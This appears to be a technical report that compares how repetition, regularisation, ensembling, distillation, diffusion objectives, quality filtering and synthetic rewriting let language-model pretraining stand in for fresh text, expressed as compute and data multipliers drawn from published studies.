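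These conversions rest on a scaling law fitted to only six runs, and the measured increases in loss were between 1 and 4%. The experiment also repeated only exact copies of whole documents and tested only one share of repeated data. Still, it shows that the value of a repeated token can be well below zero even when most of the corpus is fresh. The average number of epochs for the whole corpus would hide this, because it can stay close to one even when a few documents are repeated 150 times.

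### How far compute can replace text

The table below gives the least compute, as a multiple of Chinchilla's, that a developer needs to reach three levels of loss with only Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, which can be repeated. The figures combine the refitted Chinchilla constants with each team's rule for repeated tokens, and assume the developer can choose any network size and stop partway through an epoch.

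| How repeated tokens count | Loss of 1.940 | Loss of 1.913 | Loss of 1.886 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not needed, as fresh text is available | 4 | 16 | 100 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues, R* = 15 | 4.1 | 17 | 125 |
| Qin and colleagues, varying R* | 4.5 | about 30 | thousands |
| Lovelace and colleagues, simplest penalty | 4.4 | 54 | no amount |
| No repetition allowed | 4.8 | 54 | no amount |

For the smallest improvement, the multiplier stays between 4 and 5 whichever rule is used, and a little repetition partly makes up for the lack of fresh text. For the largest, the multiplier ranges from 125 to infinity, meaning that no amount of compute would be enough. Under the penalty of Lovelace and colleagues, the two lower losses require networks so large that even part of a second epoch does more harm than good.

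These rules all come from much smaller networks. The largest had 9 billion parameters for Muennighoff and colleagues, 1 billion for Lovelace and colleagues and 600 million for Qin and colleagues. The table also mixes constants from different corpora. A developer therefore can't use it to work out what a particular dataset is worth. But the disagreement between the rules is a problem for any account that converts data into compute, because the conversion depends on a quantity that researchers have measured only in small networks and with conflicting results.

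Chai and Xiong's runs suggest that compute and text are complements more than substitutes. With 500 million unique tokens, their fitted law puts the lowest loss at 164 million parameters, about five epochs and 2.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. Within the range of network sizes and training lengths they tested, using more compute than that raises the loss. With a billion unique tokens, the lowest loss comes at 297 million parameters, again between five and six epochs, and 9.9 × 10¹⁸ operations. Doubling the unique text thus lets a developer use almost four times as much compute before the loss starts to rise, at least with a recipe that does nothing to prevent overfitting.

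## Experiments on a fixed corpus with unrestricted compute

Kim and colleagues looked for training recipes that prevent overfitting. They trained models on 200 million tokens of web text and tried to get the loss as low as possible, with no limit on compute.

They started from a standard recipe, keeping weight decay at its usual value of 0.1 while they tuned the learning rate, the number of epochs and the size of the network. A network of 300 million parameters improved at first with repeated passes over the data, then overfitted. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and a network of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million. The best loss at any size was about 3.75.

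### Stronger weight decay

Stronger weight decay reduces overfitting, as Lovelace and colleagues also found. Kim and colleagues tuned it separately for each network size, together with the learning rate and the number of epochs, until changing any one setting made the loss worse. The best weight decay was 0.8 for 150 million parameters and 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, for 600 million and 1.4 billion. Loss then fell steadily as networks grew:

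L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

N is the number of parameters in billions. The constant 3.43 is the loss floor of this recipe, the lowest loss it could reach on these 200 million tokens with an infinitely large network. The exponent is close to 1, so doubling the network roughly halves the distance to the floor. In the Chinchilla law the exponent is about 0.35, and doubling the network removes only about a fifth of the corresponding distance. Loss therefore approaches the floor quickly here as the network grows, and at 1.4 billion parameters the fitted loss is already within 0.04 of it, which leaves little to gain from larger networks.

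Loss falls steadily as networks grow only when each size is tuned separately. When Kim and colleagues used the smallest network's best weight decay for every size, loss no longer fell consistently. A developer who tuned only small networks could easily conclude that large ones are useless when text is scarce.

### Ensembles

An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks trained separately, with different starting weights and data orders. As Kim and colleagues added networks of 300 million parameters to an ensemble, its loss approached a floor of 3.34. Three networks were enough to bring the loss below 3.43.

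The best settings for a large ensemble differed from those for a single network. Doubling the epochs and halving the weight decay made each member overfit more, yet lowered the ensemble's floor to 3.27. Kim and colleagues suggest that separately trained networks pick up different features of the same text, so that averaging combines what they have learned. Separate training seems essential, since ten jointly trained networks beat a single network by only 0.02.

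Their joint recipe increases both the number of members and the size of each. To estimate its floor, they extrapolated to infinitely many members at each of four network sizes. They then fitted a curve through the four resulting floors and extrapolated it to infinite network size, which gave a floor of 3.17.

### From a loss floor to a data multiplier

Kim and colleagues expressed these gains in data by estimating how much text the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss. They tuned the standard recipe on corpora of 200 million, 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and fitted a curve to the best loss on each. The curve reaches a loss of 3.17 at about 1.03 billion tokens. Dividing by the joint recipe's 200 million tokens gives a data multiplier of 5.17.

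| Recipe on 200 million tokens | Loss | Data multiplier | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, best network | 3.75 | 1 | Measured |
| Strong weight decay, 1.4 billion parameters | about 3.46 | 2.09 | Measured |
| Strong weight decay, infinite network | 3.43 | 2.29 | Extrapolated |
| Five networks of 1.4 billion parameters | about 3.26 | 3.75 | Measured |
| Infinitely many infinite networks | 3.17 | 5.17 | Extrapolated |

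(The two approximate losses come from the fitted curves.) Converting a loss into data needs no extrapolation here, because 1.03 billion tokens is within the range of corpus sizes that Kim and colleagues tried. The joint floor of 3.17 is uncertain because it comes from a curve fitted to the results of other curves. Even the single-network floor of 3.43 comes from a curve with three constants, fitted to only four network sizes. Repeating that fit with other random seeds moved the floor by at most 0.02, which would change the data multiplier by about 6%. They didn't test the joint floor this way, and they advise readers to treat all the floors as rough estimates. But most of the gain doesn't depend on the floors, since an ensemble they actually trained has a multiplier of 3.75.

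Kim and colleagues also argue that the data multiplier would stay about the same on larger corpora. Their fitted curves for the three recipes have similar exponents, between 0.23 and 0.24, and similar limits for infinite data, between 1.89 and 1.96. If the exponents and limits were exactly equal across recipes, the multiplier would be constant.

Xu and colleagues got a very different limit from similar experiments. Their law, SoftQ, has one term in which network size and unique tokens interact:

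L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The constant ρ controls how sharply the main constraint switches from parameters to data. SoftQ fits Kim and colleagues' runs with a typical error of 0.008, compared with 0.040 for the additive Chinchilla form. In Xu and colleagues' fit, the floor for an infinitely large network is 0.306 + 2.249·U^−0.125, with U in billions of tokens. With infinite data, this floor would be about 0.3 instead of 1.9. Neither team trained on more than 1.6 billion unique tokens, so it would be unwise to rely on either curve for a corpus of trillions of tokens.

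### Infinite in compute, modest in data

A recipe that reaches a loss below another's floor has no finite compute multiplier over the other, as in the earlier example of a developer who runs out of text. Kim and colleagues' results include a case that hardly depends on extrapolation. With strong weight decay, a network of 300 million parameters reached a loss of 3.57. The standard recipe never got below 3.75, and its loss rose beyond 600 million parameters. Measured in data, however, the gain is finite and fairly small, because the standard recipe could reach 3.57 with about 1.5 times as much text.

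The contrast is even greater for the three-member ensemble. Training it took about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, not much more than the 1.3 × 10¹⁹ for the network of 1.4 billion parameters. Its loss was between 3.37 and 3.43, so if the estimated floor is right, no single network could match it on the same text, and its compute multiplier is infinite. Yet by the fitted data law, the improvement is quite small, because a large enough single network could match the ensemble with at most 20% more text.

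The compute multiplier is also far more sensitive to small errors in the estimated floor. If the true floor for single networks were slightly below the ensemble's loss, it would drop from infinite to finite, while the data multiplier would hardly change.

Whether extra compute can substitute for more data also depends on the training recipe. With weight decay of 0.1, no amount of compute on 200 million tokens could match doubling the corpus. With strong weight decay, the network of 1.4 billion parameters did match it, using about 4.7 times the compute of the best standard run. More text still helps with strong weight decay, since the loss floor on 400 million tokens should be about 3.2, which no single network trained this way on 200 million could reach.

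### Distillation and continued training on mathematics

An ensemble of eight networks takes eight times as much compute to run as one of its members. Kim and colleagues reduced this compute by distillation, in which a new network (the student) learns from text that the trained networks (the teachers) generate. Eight teachers of 300 million parameters each had a loss of 3.32 as an ensemble. A student of the same size as one teacher, trained on a mixture of their output and the original corpus, reached 3.36. The best network of that size without distillation had reached 3.57, so the student kept 83% of the ensemble's gain with an eighth of the parameters.

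The student is a single network of modest size, but its loss is below 3.43, which Kim and colleagues estimated as the floor for single networks of any size. That floor therefore applies to one way of training and is not a hard limit for the corpus or for single networks. Distillation, including training the teachers and generating their text, took roughly 27 times the compute used to train the best ordinary network of the student's size. The student alone processed about 33 billion tokens, ten times as many as that ordinary network.

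Distillation worked even with one teacher the same size as the student. The teacher had a loss of 3.71 and the student reached 3.44. When the student trained only on the teacher's text, without the original corpus, its loss was 4.07.

Kim and colleagues report their largest data saving, a factor of 17.5, from continued training on mathematics. They started with Llama 3.2 3B, a pretrained model from Meta, and used 4 billion tokens from a mathematical corpus of 73 billion. An ensemble of eight models, each trained for four epochs on the 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests. A single model trained once on all 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%.

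This factor depends heavily on how well the comparison run was tuned. The run on 73 billion tokens kept the batch size (the amount of text a network processes between parameter updates) that the makers of the corpus had used. On 4 billion tokens, a smaller batch and three extra epochs raised a single network's score from 30.6% to 35.8%, about half of the total gain. An ensemble of four networks scored 40.4%. It processed about 64 billion tokens, so it beat the run on the full corpus with less compute as well as less data. This is good evidence that the original recipe was wasteful, but it doesn't show how much compute can replace a given amount of data.

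### Newer recipes, lower floors

Several teams improved on these recipes in 2026. Baron and colleagues worked with 100 million tokens and fitted formulas for the best settings at each scale. Their best weight decay rises with network size (as N^0.40) and with the number of epochs (as R^0.66), and falls as the corpus grows (as U^−0.87). An earlier recipe with fixed settings reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10¹⁹ operations, and its loss rose with more compute. With their formulas and ensembling, the loss was 3.27 at 10¹⁹ operations and below 3.20 at 10²⁰. Without ensembling, the loss with their formulas also rose at high compute, perhaps because they had to extrapolate to much larger networks or more epochs than they had tried.

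Kim and colleagues chose their batch size from runs of one epoch, but Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, tuned it for repeated data, using a billion unique tokens. For a network of 1.5 billion parameters, reducing the batch from 512 sequences to 64 lowered the best loss from 3.124 to 2.977 and raised the best number of epochs from 8 to 20. Smaller batches make training noisier, which probably helps prevent overfitting. Min also recombined documents into new sequences each epoch, made the input and output layers share word representations, and applied weight decay to those representations. These changes lowered the loss further to 2.946 and made 32 epochs worthwhile. With a small enough batch, weight decay mattered much less, so different ways of preventing overfitting provide overlapping gains.

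Xu and colleagues found a method that gives a further gain when combined with strong weight decay. They also train the network to predict the next token when random parts of the preceding text are hidden. This lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter network trained on 100 million tokens by 0.03. For corpora of 200 million to 400 million tokens, they estimate from extrapolated loss floors that the method is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique data.

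Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, built an ensemble with less compute by saving many copies of a network during one long training run. They raised and lowered the learning rate so that the copies differed, and trained each new copy partly to imitate the previous one. With 1.8 billion parameters and 100 million tokens, this matched an ensemble of eight separately trained networks after 56 epochs in total instead of 256, a 4.6-fold reduction. Running the previous copy as a teacher adds up to a third to the arithmetic, so the compute saving is closer to 3.5-fold.

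When both methods used 256 epochs, the data multiplier over a simpler baseline was about 12 for the new method and 10 for the old ensemble. The new method's gain over the old ensemble was therefore equivalent to about 3.5 times the compute but only 1.2 times the data. With 960 epochs, the data multiplier rose to 12.9. These figures aren't comparable with Kim and colleagues' 5.17 because the baseline is different, so a data multiplier, like a compute multiplier, has to be reported with the recipe it improves on.

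### Diffusion language models

Standard language models are autoregressive, meaning that they predict the next token. A masked diffusion model learns to fill in tokens hidden at random, using the text on both sides. The hidden tokens change each epoch, so the model can learn something new from a passage it has already seen. When text is plentiful, diffusion models use compute less efficiently, and earlier studies found that they needed up to 16 times as much as autoregressive models to reach the same loss.

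In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 diffusion models and 100 autoregressive models on 25 million to 100 million unique tokens. With 100 million tokens, the best autoregressive model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 epochs, and the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500. They also fitted Muennighoff and colleagues' formula for repeated data, in which the constant R* limits how far repetition can substitute for new text. R* was about 500 for diffusion models and 31 for autoregressive ones.

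The diffusion models performed better only after a large amount of compute. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach this crossover grows as U^2.17, where U is the corpus size, so doubling the corpus multiplies that compute by about 4.5. Their formula gives a crossover at 4.7 × 10¹⁹ operations for 100 million tokens and about 7 × 10²¹ for a billion.

*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with more text. A diffusion model with a billion parameters did about as well on 500 million unique tokens as an autoregressive model did on 1.5 billion, a data multiplier of at least 3. They estimate that diffusion models need over 100 times the training compute to reach their best performance. Higher-quality text delayed the crossover, and larger networks brought it forward. Diffusion models also overfitted eventually,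 but much later than autoregressive models.

Later experiments cast doubt on how much of this advantage comes from diffusion itself. Xu and colleagues point out that both teams used the usual weight decay of 0.1, which is too weak for an autoregressive model trained on repeated data. They reran the comparison using models with 257 million parameters and 100 million tokens of data.

| Weight decay | Autoregressive loss | Diffusion loss |
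|---|---|---|
| Usual (0.1) | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

Strong weight decay improved both models and removed the diffusion model's lead. The loss reported for a diffusion model is only an upper limit on its true loss, so this result doesn't show that the autoregressive model was better.

In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) came to a similar conclusion using test scores. They trained networks of 600 million parameters for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens. The diffusion model averaged 48.1% on six tests, and the ordinary autoregressive model averaged 46.8%. Raising weight decay to 0.5 took the autoregressive model to 50.0%, and switching off a random tenth of the activations in some of its layers (dropout) took it to 51.3%. Hiding random input tokens while keeping the autoregressive objective gave 48.0%, almost the same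 as the diffusion model.

Ni and colleagues had also tried dropout and hidden tokens, but neither closed the gap. They trained larger networks on less text, with one unique token per parameter, compared with five in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Diffusion models also keep improving for hundreds of epochs, so they might regain the lead in longer runs. No one has yet compared the two types using the best settings for each and training both until they stop improving. Until someone does, the threefold data multiplier is best read as an advantage over weakly regularized autoregressive models.

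Ni and colleagues also found that some autoregressive models kept improving on tests after their loss had started to rise. These models became overconfident, which raises loss sharply when they are wrong, but they still got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, test scores took about twice as many epochs as loss to start getting worse. A model may therefore keep learning useful skills from the same text after its loss has stopped improving.

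### The cost on larger corpora

All of these corpora are tiny by commercial standards. Kim and colleagues' largest had 1.6 billion tokens, about a ten-thousandth of the largest published training sets of 2024. Their best measured ensemble on 200 million tokens consisted of five networks of 1.4 billion parameters, each trained for 16 epochs. At 20 tokens per parameter, a developer would instead train one network of 10 million parameters for one epoch, which takes about 11,000 times less compute. The same ratio for Chinchilla's corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens would mean about 6.6 × 10²⁷ operations. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, an 11,000-fold increase would take almost six years.

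Developers could stop well short of that and still get some of the benefit. Baron and colleagues estimate that, for a corpus of U tokens, training a second network becomes a better use of compute than enlarging the first at about 1.4 × 10⁴ × U^1.9 operations. This is 2 × 10¹⁹ for 100 million tokens and 1.7 × 10²⁷ for Chinchilla's corpus. Prabhudesai and colleagues' formula puts the crossover for diffusion models on that corpus at 5 × 10²⁸, about 80,000 times Chinchilla's training compute. Both formulas are extrapolated over a more than thousandfold range in corpus size. If they are even roughly right, these methods will matter first in fields with little text, such as medical records or rare languages, and much later for general web text.

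Time may be a tighter limit than compute. Small batches require many updates, and each update must wait for the previous one, so adding processors speeds up training only to a point. Min estimates that training a network of 70 billion parameters on 10 trillion unique tokens until it stopped improving much could take more than 20 years. A developer with a deadline would have to use larger batches and accept a higher loss, although Min also found cases where a smaller batch on fewer processors gave a lower loss in the same time.

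## Experiments that vary how strictly data is filtered

Web text is scarce partly because developers throw most of it away. DCLM-Baseline, the best dataset from Li and colleagues' DataComp-LM, contains 3.8 trillion tokens from a crawl of 240 trillion. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 190 billion parameters in one pass, while the whole crawl would be enough for one with 12 trillion. The value of strict filtering therefore depends on how much compute the developer has for training on the text that remains.

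### How a quality filter works

Developers usually start with simple rules that remove pages such as those in other languages or those that repeat the same lines. Many then use a classifier, a small model that scores each page for quality. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The developer collects a small set of good documents, such as clear answers from an online forum, and trains the classifier to tell them apart from ordinary web pages. A page's score is the estimated probability that it belongs to the good set, and the developer keeps the top-scoring share of pages.

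A perfect classifier of this kind would rank pages by how probable they are among the good documents divided by how probable they are among ordinary web pages. A page can therefore score well by being unlike the rest of the web, as well as by resembling the good documents. Nait Saada and colleagues argue that filtering helps mainly by removing bad pages. The scores can also reflect irrelevant features, such as length. One popular set of good documents contains short texts, and a classifier trained on it favoured short pages.

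Filtering raises the average value of a token but leaves fewer tokens. If the discarded pages are merely less useful than the rest, they still add some value, and a developer with enough compute should eventually include them. If they do harm, the filtered corpus could remain better at any compute budget.

### When unfiltered text wins

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) were the first to argue, in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, that the right filter depends on compute. They trained CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, on data from a pool of 128 million image–caption pairs. A popular filter keeps the 10% of pairs whose captions fit their images best. After 128 million training samples, models trained on the filtered data scored 7.5 points higher on average across 18 tests than models trained on the full pool. After about 450 million samples, the models trained on the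 full pool had overtaken them. By then, each pair had been seen about 35 times in the filtered data and about 3.5 times in the full pool.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked whether language models need filtering at all. They drew a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and applied five filters to it.

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left |
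|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two very common English words | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition | Pages without much repeated text | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English | Pages that a classifier labels as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass these and similar rules | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline | The best of RefinedWeb, without duplicates | 2.1% | 14 million |

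They trained networks of different sizes on each corpus, with increasing numbers of passes over the data, and measured the average loss on three sets of held-out text (ordinary web pages from C4, educational pages and text written by a language model). All three sets are cleaner than the raw crawl, so any similarity between training and test text favoured the filtered data.

For models with 15 million parameters, the unfiltered sample looked unlikely ever to catch up with any filter except DCLM-Baseline. For models with 330 million or more, it overtook all five filters after enough training, and it did so sooner in larger models. At a billion parameters, it gave the lowest loss of any corpus, 3.37. Ranked by the best loss at each compute budget, the unfiltered sample went from worst to best as compute grew.

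The 14 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline were too few for a fair test, so Mohri and colleagues also tried 100 million. Training on the unfiltered sample still gave better results once the network and the training run were large enough.

They then added junk to the sample to see how bad text has to be before it does harm. One kind was random strings of made-up words, and the other was additional Common Crawl pages with their words in random order. Both kinds raised the smallest network's loss. At 330 million parameters, networks trained on most of the mixtures with shuffled pages had a lower loss than the network trained on the plain sample after about 11 billion training tokens. The exception was the network trained on eight times as much shuffled text as normal text, and its loss was still falling when training stopped. Shuffled pages may have helped because they still show which words tend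 to occur together. Random strings carry no such information, but the harm they did mostly faded as networks grew.

False statements should do more damage than uninformative text, since a network repeatedly trained on the claim that Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn it. Mohri and colleagues used a language model to check web pages related to exam questions in four subjects, and found that pages supporting the correct answer outnumbered those contradicting it by more than ten to one. The check was brief, but it suggests that most of what filters remove is uninformative rather than misleading.

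### A multiplier that falls below one

When two curves cross, the compute multiplier is above 1 before the crossing, 1 at the crossing and below 1 after it. The effective-data formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, with R* = 15, can illustrate this change. Suppose a filter keeps a tenth of a pool, and each token it keeps is worth 2.6 average tokens, which is the average multiplier that *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports for DCLM-Baseline over the RefinedWeb pool it came from. The network stays the same size, so compute is proportional to the number of training tokens.

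| Tokens trained on, as a multiple of the pool | Passes over the filtered tenth | Compute multiplier of the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.6 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 20 | 1.6 |
| 4.2 | 42 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 80 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 160 | 0.28 |

The filtered tenth has 26% of the pool's total value. Under this formula, unlimited repetition raises that to at most 4.2 times the pool's total value. Training on the unfiltered pool reaches the same loss after about four and a half passes. No amount of training on the filtered text can reach a lower loss, so the filter's multiplier is zero for any lower target.

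A multiplier measured in small runs provides little information about the lower rows of this table. Patel and Han's twelvefold gain has the same limitation, but data scarcity would raise that multiplier rather than lower it, because their newest corpus is much larger than their oldest.

When Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with RefinedWeb on larger samples, the crossing took more passes as the sample grew, whereas the formula puts it at the same number of passes for a pool of any size. A network of a billion parameters needed about one pass over an unfiltered sample of 670 million tokens to beat its best result from RefinedWeb at any training length. It needed about three passes over 2 billion tokens and ten over 10 billion. Overfitting, which the formula ignores, is a likely reason, because RefinedWeb left the network only 87 million tokens of the smallest sample to train on.

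### Repeating the best text

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, found more support for strict filtering. They compared ten passes over DCLM-Baseline with one pass over RefinedWeb, which is ten times larger, so both runs processed the same number of tokens. Models trained on DCLM-Baseline, the more strictly filtered dataset, scored better on 22 tests at several compute budgets. The largest runs trained models with 12.6 billion parameters on 252 billion tokens, which takes about 1.9 × 10²² operations.

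This result depended on stronger weight decay. In the largest runs, doubling weight decay from its usual setting raised the score after ten passes from 48.9 to 52.3. Training for a single pass over ten times as much DCLM-Baseline text gave a score of 55.0. Fang and colleagues suggest increasing weight decay roughly with the square root of the number of passes.

Less strictly filtered text could still do better with more compute, because they compared the filter with only one pass over RefinedWeb. In the table above, the filter still has a multiplier of 2.1 at that point. They expect RefinedWeb to do better if a developer has so much compute that the choice is between a few passes over RefinedWeb and very many over DCLM-Baseline.

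Weight decay may also have affected the results of Mohri and colleagues, who tuned it between 0.1 and 0.5. Kim and colleagues found that values up to 3.2 worked best for networks of similar size trained on 200 million tokens. The two ranges aren't directly comparable because the effect of weight decay also depends on the learning rate. But smaller datasets generally need more weight decay, so higher values would probably have helped the filtered subsets most and delayed the crossing.

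Fang and colleagues also tried using each document's quality score to decide how many times to repeat it, rather than only whether to keep it. When they had to pick 138 billion training tokens from a pool of 280 billion that contained many duplicates, the best plan repeated top documents up to five times and weaker ones less often. It scored 41.2, compared with 40.4 for spreading the repeats evenly over the good documents and 34.1 for a random sample. When they could pick from the full 3.8 trillion tokens, repetition gave no benefit.

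### From a small sample to the whole crawl

The compute needed for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text rises steeply with the size of the pool. In the billion-parameter runs of Mohri and colleagues, it was roughly 4 × 10¹⁸ operations for a pool of 670 million tokens, 4 × 10¹⁹ for 2 billion and 6 × 10²⁰ for 10 billion. The largest pool was about 15 times the size of the smallest and needed about 150 times the compute.

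The forecast for the full 240 trillion tokens combined results from several network sizes in two ways. One fixed the ratio of training tokens to parameters at 600, and the other fixed the number of passes over the data at four. Both gave a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes and a forecast that the raw crawl would start to beat RefinedWeb at around 10³⁰ operations.

The largest training run known to Epoch AI is Grok 4's, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so the forecast is for 2,000 times as much. If frontier training compute kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach that level a little under five years after Grok 4's release in July 2025. At 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of AI chip sales, it would take more than eight years. Developers may already have completed larger runs without publishing how much compute they used.

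The two versions of the forecast imply very different training runs. At 600 tokens per parameter, 10³⁰ operations would train a model with about 17 trillion parameters for 42 passes over the crawl. With four passes, the same compute would train a model with about 170 trillion parameters. The agreement between the two versions supports the arithmetic, but both extrapolate from pools of at most 10 billion tokens to one 24,000 times larger, and some of the crossing points they are based on are themselves extrapolated. An error of 0.2 in the fitted exponent would change the forecast by a factor of about 7.5.

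It is also unclear whether duplicates would bring the crossing forward or delay it. They are much more common in the full crawl than in a small random sample of the web. Fang and colleagues found that near-duplicates made up 33% of one version of DCLM-Baseline and 83% of a version built from 20 times as many web archive files. RefinedWeb contained fewer, but their share rose there too. The forecast also concerns only RefinedWeb, so a looser filter, perhaps one that removes only unreadable pages, might keep its advantage for longer.

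### Filtering when text is plentiful

Repetition isn't the only reason for the best filter to change with scale. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* varied the strictness of its filter, which favours pages resembling test questions, without repeating any data. On one pool, keeping the top 3% of tokens was best at 10²⁰ operations and keeping 10% was best at around 10²². The fitted rule is:

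F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

F is the best percentage to keep and C is training compute. At 10²³ operations, the rule gives about 22%, and 30% is the predicted best of the four shares tested (3%, 10%, 30% and 100%). This prediction extrapolates from runs of at most 6 × 10²¹ operations. The trend fits Patel and Han's suggestion that large networks have more capacity for lower-quality text.

The trend was weaker on a second pool, where the exponent was 0.14 and the best share to keep was only 10% at 10²³ operations. If each power law is extended until the best share reaches 100%, a developer should stop filtering at about 4 × 10²⁵ operations for the first pool and about 1.4 × 10³⁰ for the second. According to the study, a power law may not hold that far. Both pools had already been through basic cleaning, so the second figure is close to the forecast for raw Common Crawl only by coincidence.

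Direct measurements from the same study, at a fixed network size, also show that filtering helps less with longer training. With about 7 billion parameters and 140 billion training tokens, the network trained on DCLM-Baseline averaged 5.0 points higher over ten tests than the one trained on the unfiltered RefinedWeb pool. With 1.4 trillion tokens, the lead was 1.5 points, and the other network scored slightly higher on four of the ten tests. About half of the narrowing came from MMLU, a broad exam on which the network trained on unfiltered data had scored close to chance in the shorter run, so the smaller lead partly reflects how scores on this test change with scale.

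Nait Saada and colleagues looked for the same trend, also without repeating text, using several sets of good documents and networks of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. After allowing for noise, they found no clear relationship between compute and the best share of data to keep. They suspect that the other study's trend comes from its extrapolation.

The range of compute in their experiments may be part of the explanation. Their largest runs used about 9 × 10²⁰ operations. The two power laws predict that the best share only doubles or triples between 10¹⁹ operations and that level, for example from 3% to 6% or 9%. Noise in test scores could easily hide such a change. The two studies also rank pages differently, and the trend may depend on the ranking.

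Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how many passes the networks made over the looser text. Strict filtering tends to work better when a network makes at most one pass over the looser corpus, and worse when a large network makes several. The number of passes at which looser filtering becomes better also depends on network size relative to the corpus, weight decay and the choice of filter. No experiment has yet varied all of these together, so developers can't calculate that number for a given corpus from published results.

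### One filter, many multipliers

Even at a single scale, a filter's multiplier can be well above 1 on one test and below 1 on another. The table shows multipliers from *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, measured against the unfiltered RefinedWeb pool. ARC-Easy tests school science, HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most likely ending of a passage, and PIQA tests common sense about physical objects.

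| Filter | ARC-Easy | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA | Average score on ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | 10.2 | 5.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Aimed at 39 other tests | 13.5 | 7.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 3.1 |
| Aimed at these ten tests | 17.9 | 5.7 | 3.1 | 9.7 | 4.7 |

The filter aimed at other tests cut the compute needed for school science by a factor of 13.5 but doubled the compute needed for physical common sense. The filter aimed at these ten tests did well on all of them. But on the 39 other tests, a 7-billion-parameter network trained on its selection scored 44.2%, the same as one trained on unfiltered text. On the study's second pool, the filter raised the score by 3.5 points. Each multiplier is an average over the accuracy levels that both corpora reached, so a filter could have a multiplier well above 1 even if its advantage disappears at high compute.

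Stricter filtering can also improve test scores while making loss worse. Nait Saada and colleagues trained networks of 350 million parameters on increasingly strictly filtered data and measured accuracy on ARC-Easy and loss on the good documents used to guide the filter. With two of the sets of good documents, the strictest filters improved accuracy but gave a higher loss on those documents than no filtering. The same network would therefore have a multiplier above 1 when measured by test accuracy and below 1 when measured by loss on the documents that the filter was meant to match.

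The widest difference between domains comes from an experiment that deliberately removed one subject area from the training data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) looked for a way to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. They trained a classifier to mark individual medical words and phrases in a corpus of educational web pages. In the stricter of two versions, they replaced the marked tokens with a placeholder and didn't train the network to predict them.

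When Rathi and Radford filtered individual medical tokens from the training data of a 1.8-billion-parameter network, its loss on medical papers matched that of an unfiltered network trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole medical documents was equivalent to training with only 1/30 of the compute. Networks trained on filtered text scored close to chance on two medical exams. Token filtering

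slightly lowered scores in biology, and scores in other sciences and in non-scientific subjects hardly changed.

The figure of 7,000 is less certain than the pattern. At a constant ratio of tokens to parameters, the largest run used only about 870 times the compute of the smallest, so the comparison seems to extrapolate the unfiltered curve below the smallest network trained. The slowdown also grew with network size. Filtering out the medical text has a compute multiplier of about 1/7,000 for medicine and about 1 for physics. Restoring it would raise the medical multiplier into the thousands and leave physics at about 1, so an average over both subjects would depend mainly on how many medical questions the test contained.

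## Experiments with synthetic data and the cost of making it

Filtering and repetition use existing text. A developer can also have a language model write new training text, but this takes compute because the model has to run to produce every token. Patel and Han left such text out of their comparison of datasets, so their twelvefold gain doesn't include any gain from it.

Rewriting might turn a web page into a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. In distillation, the student model can train on text its teacher generates, as in Kim and colleagues' experiments, or on the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. Rewriting and distillation overlap because a rewriting model trained on more than the developer's corpus can add facts and skills that the original document lacked.

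### A scaling law that includes the cost of rewriting

Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, asked what share of the training text should be rewrites once the developer has to pay for producing them. When natural text is plentiful, their law is:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R)

R is the share of training tokens that are rewrites, and the first two terms are the Chinchilla penalties for a finite network and finite text. E depends on R because rewrites change how well the training text matches the test text. The best share is zero when the test text is the same kind of text as the natural corpus, because rewrites then only add to the mismatch. If the test includes material that rewrites cover better, a share between zero and one is best.

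The total cost of a run is:

C = 6ND + 4·N_r·R·D

For each rewritten token, a rewriter with N_r parameters uses about 2N_r operations to read the source and another 2N_r to write the new version, assuming both are the same length. Generation therefore adds a fraction (2/3)·R·N_r/N to the training compute, which is small when the new network is much larger than the rewriter.

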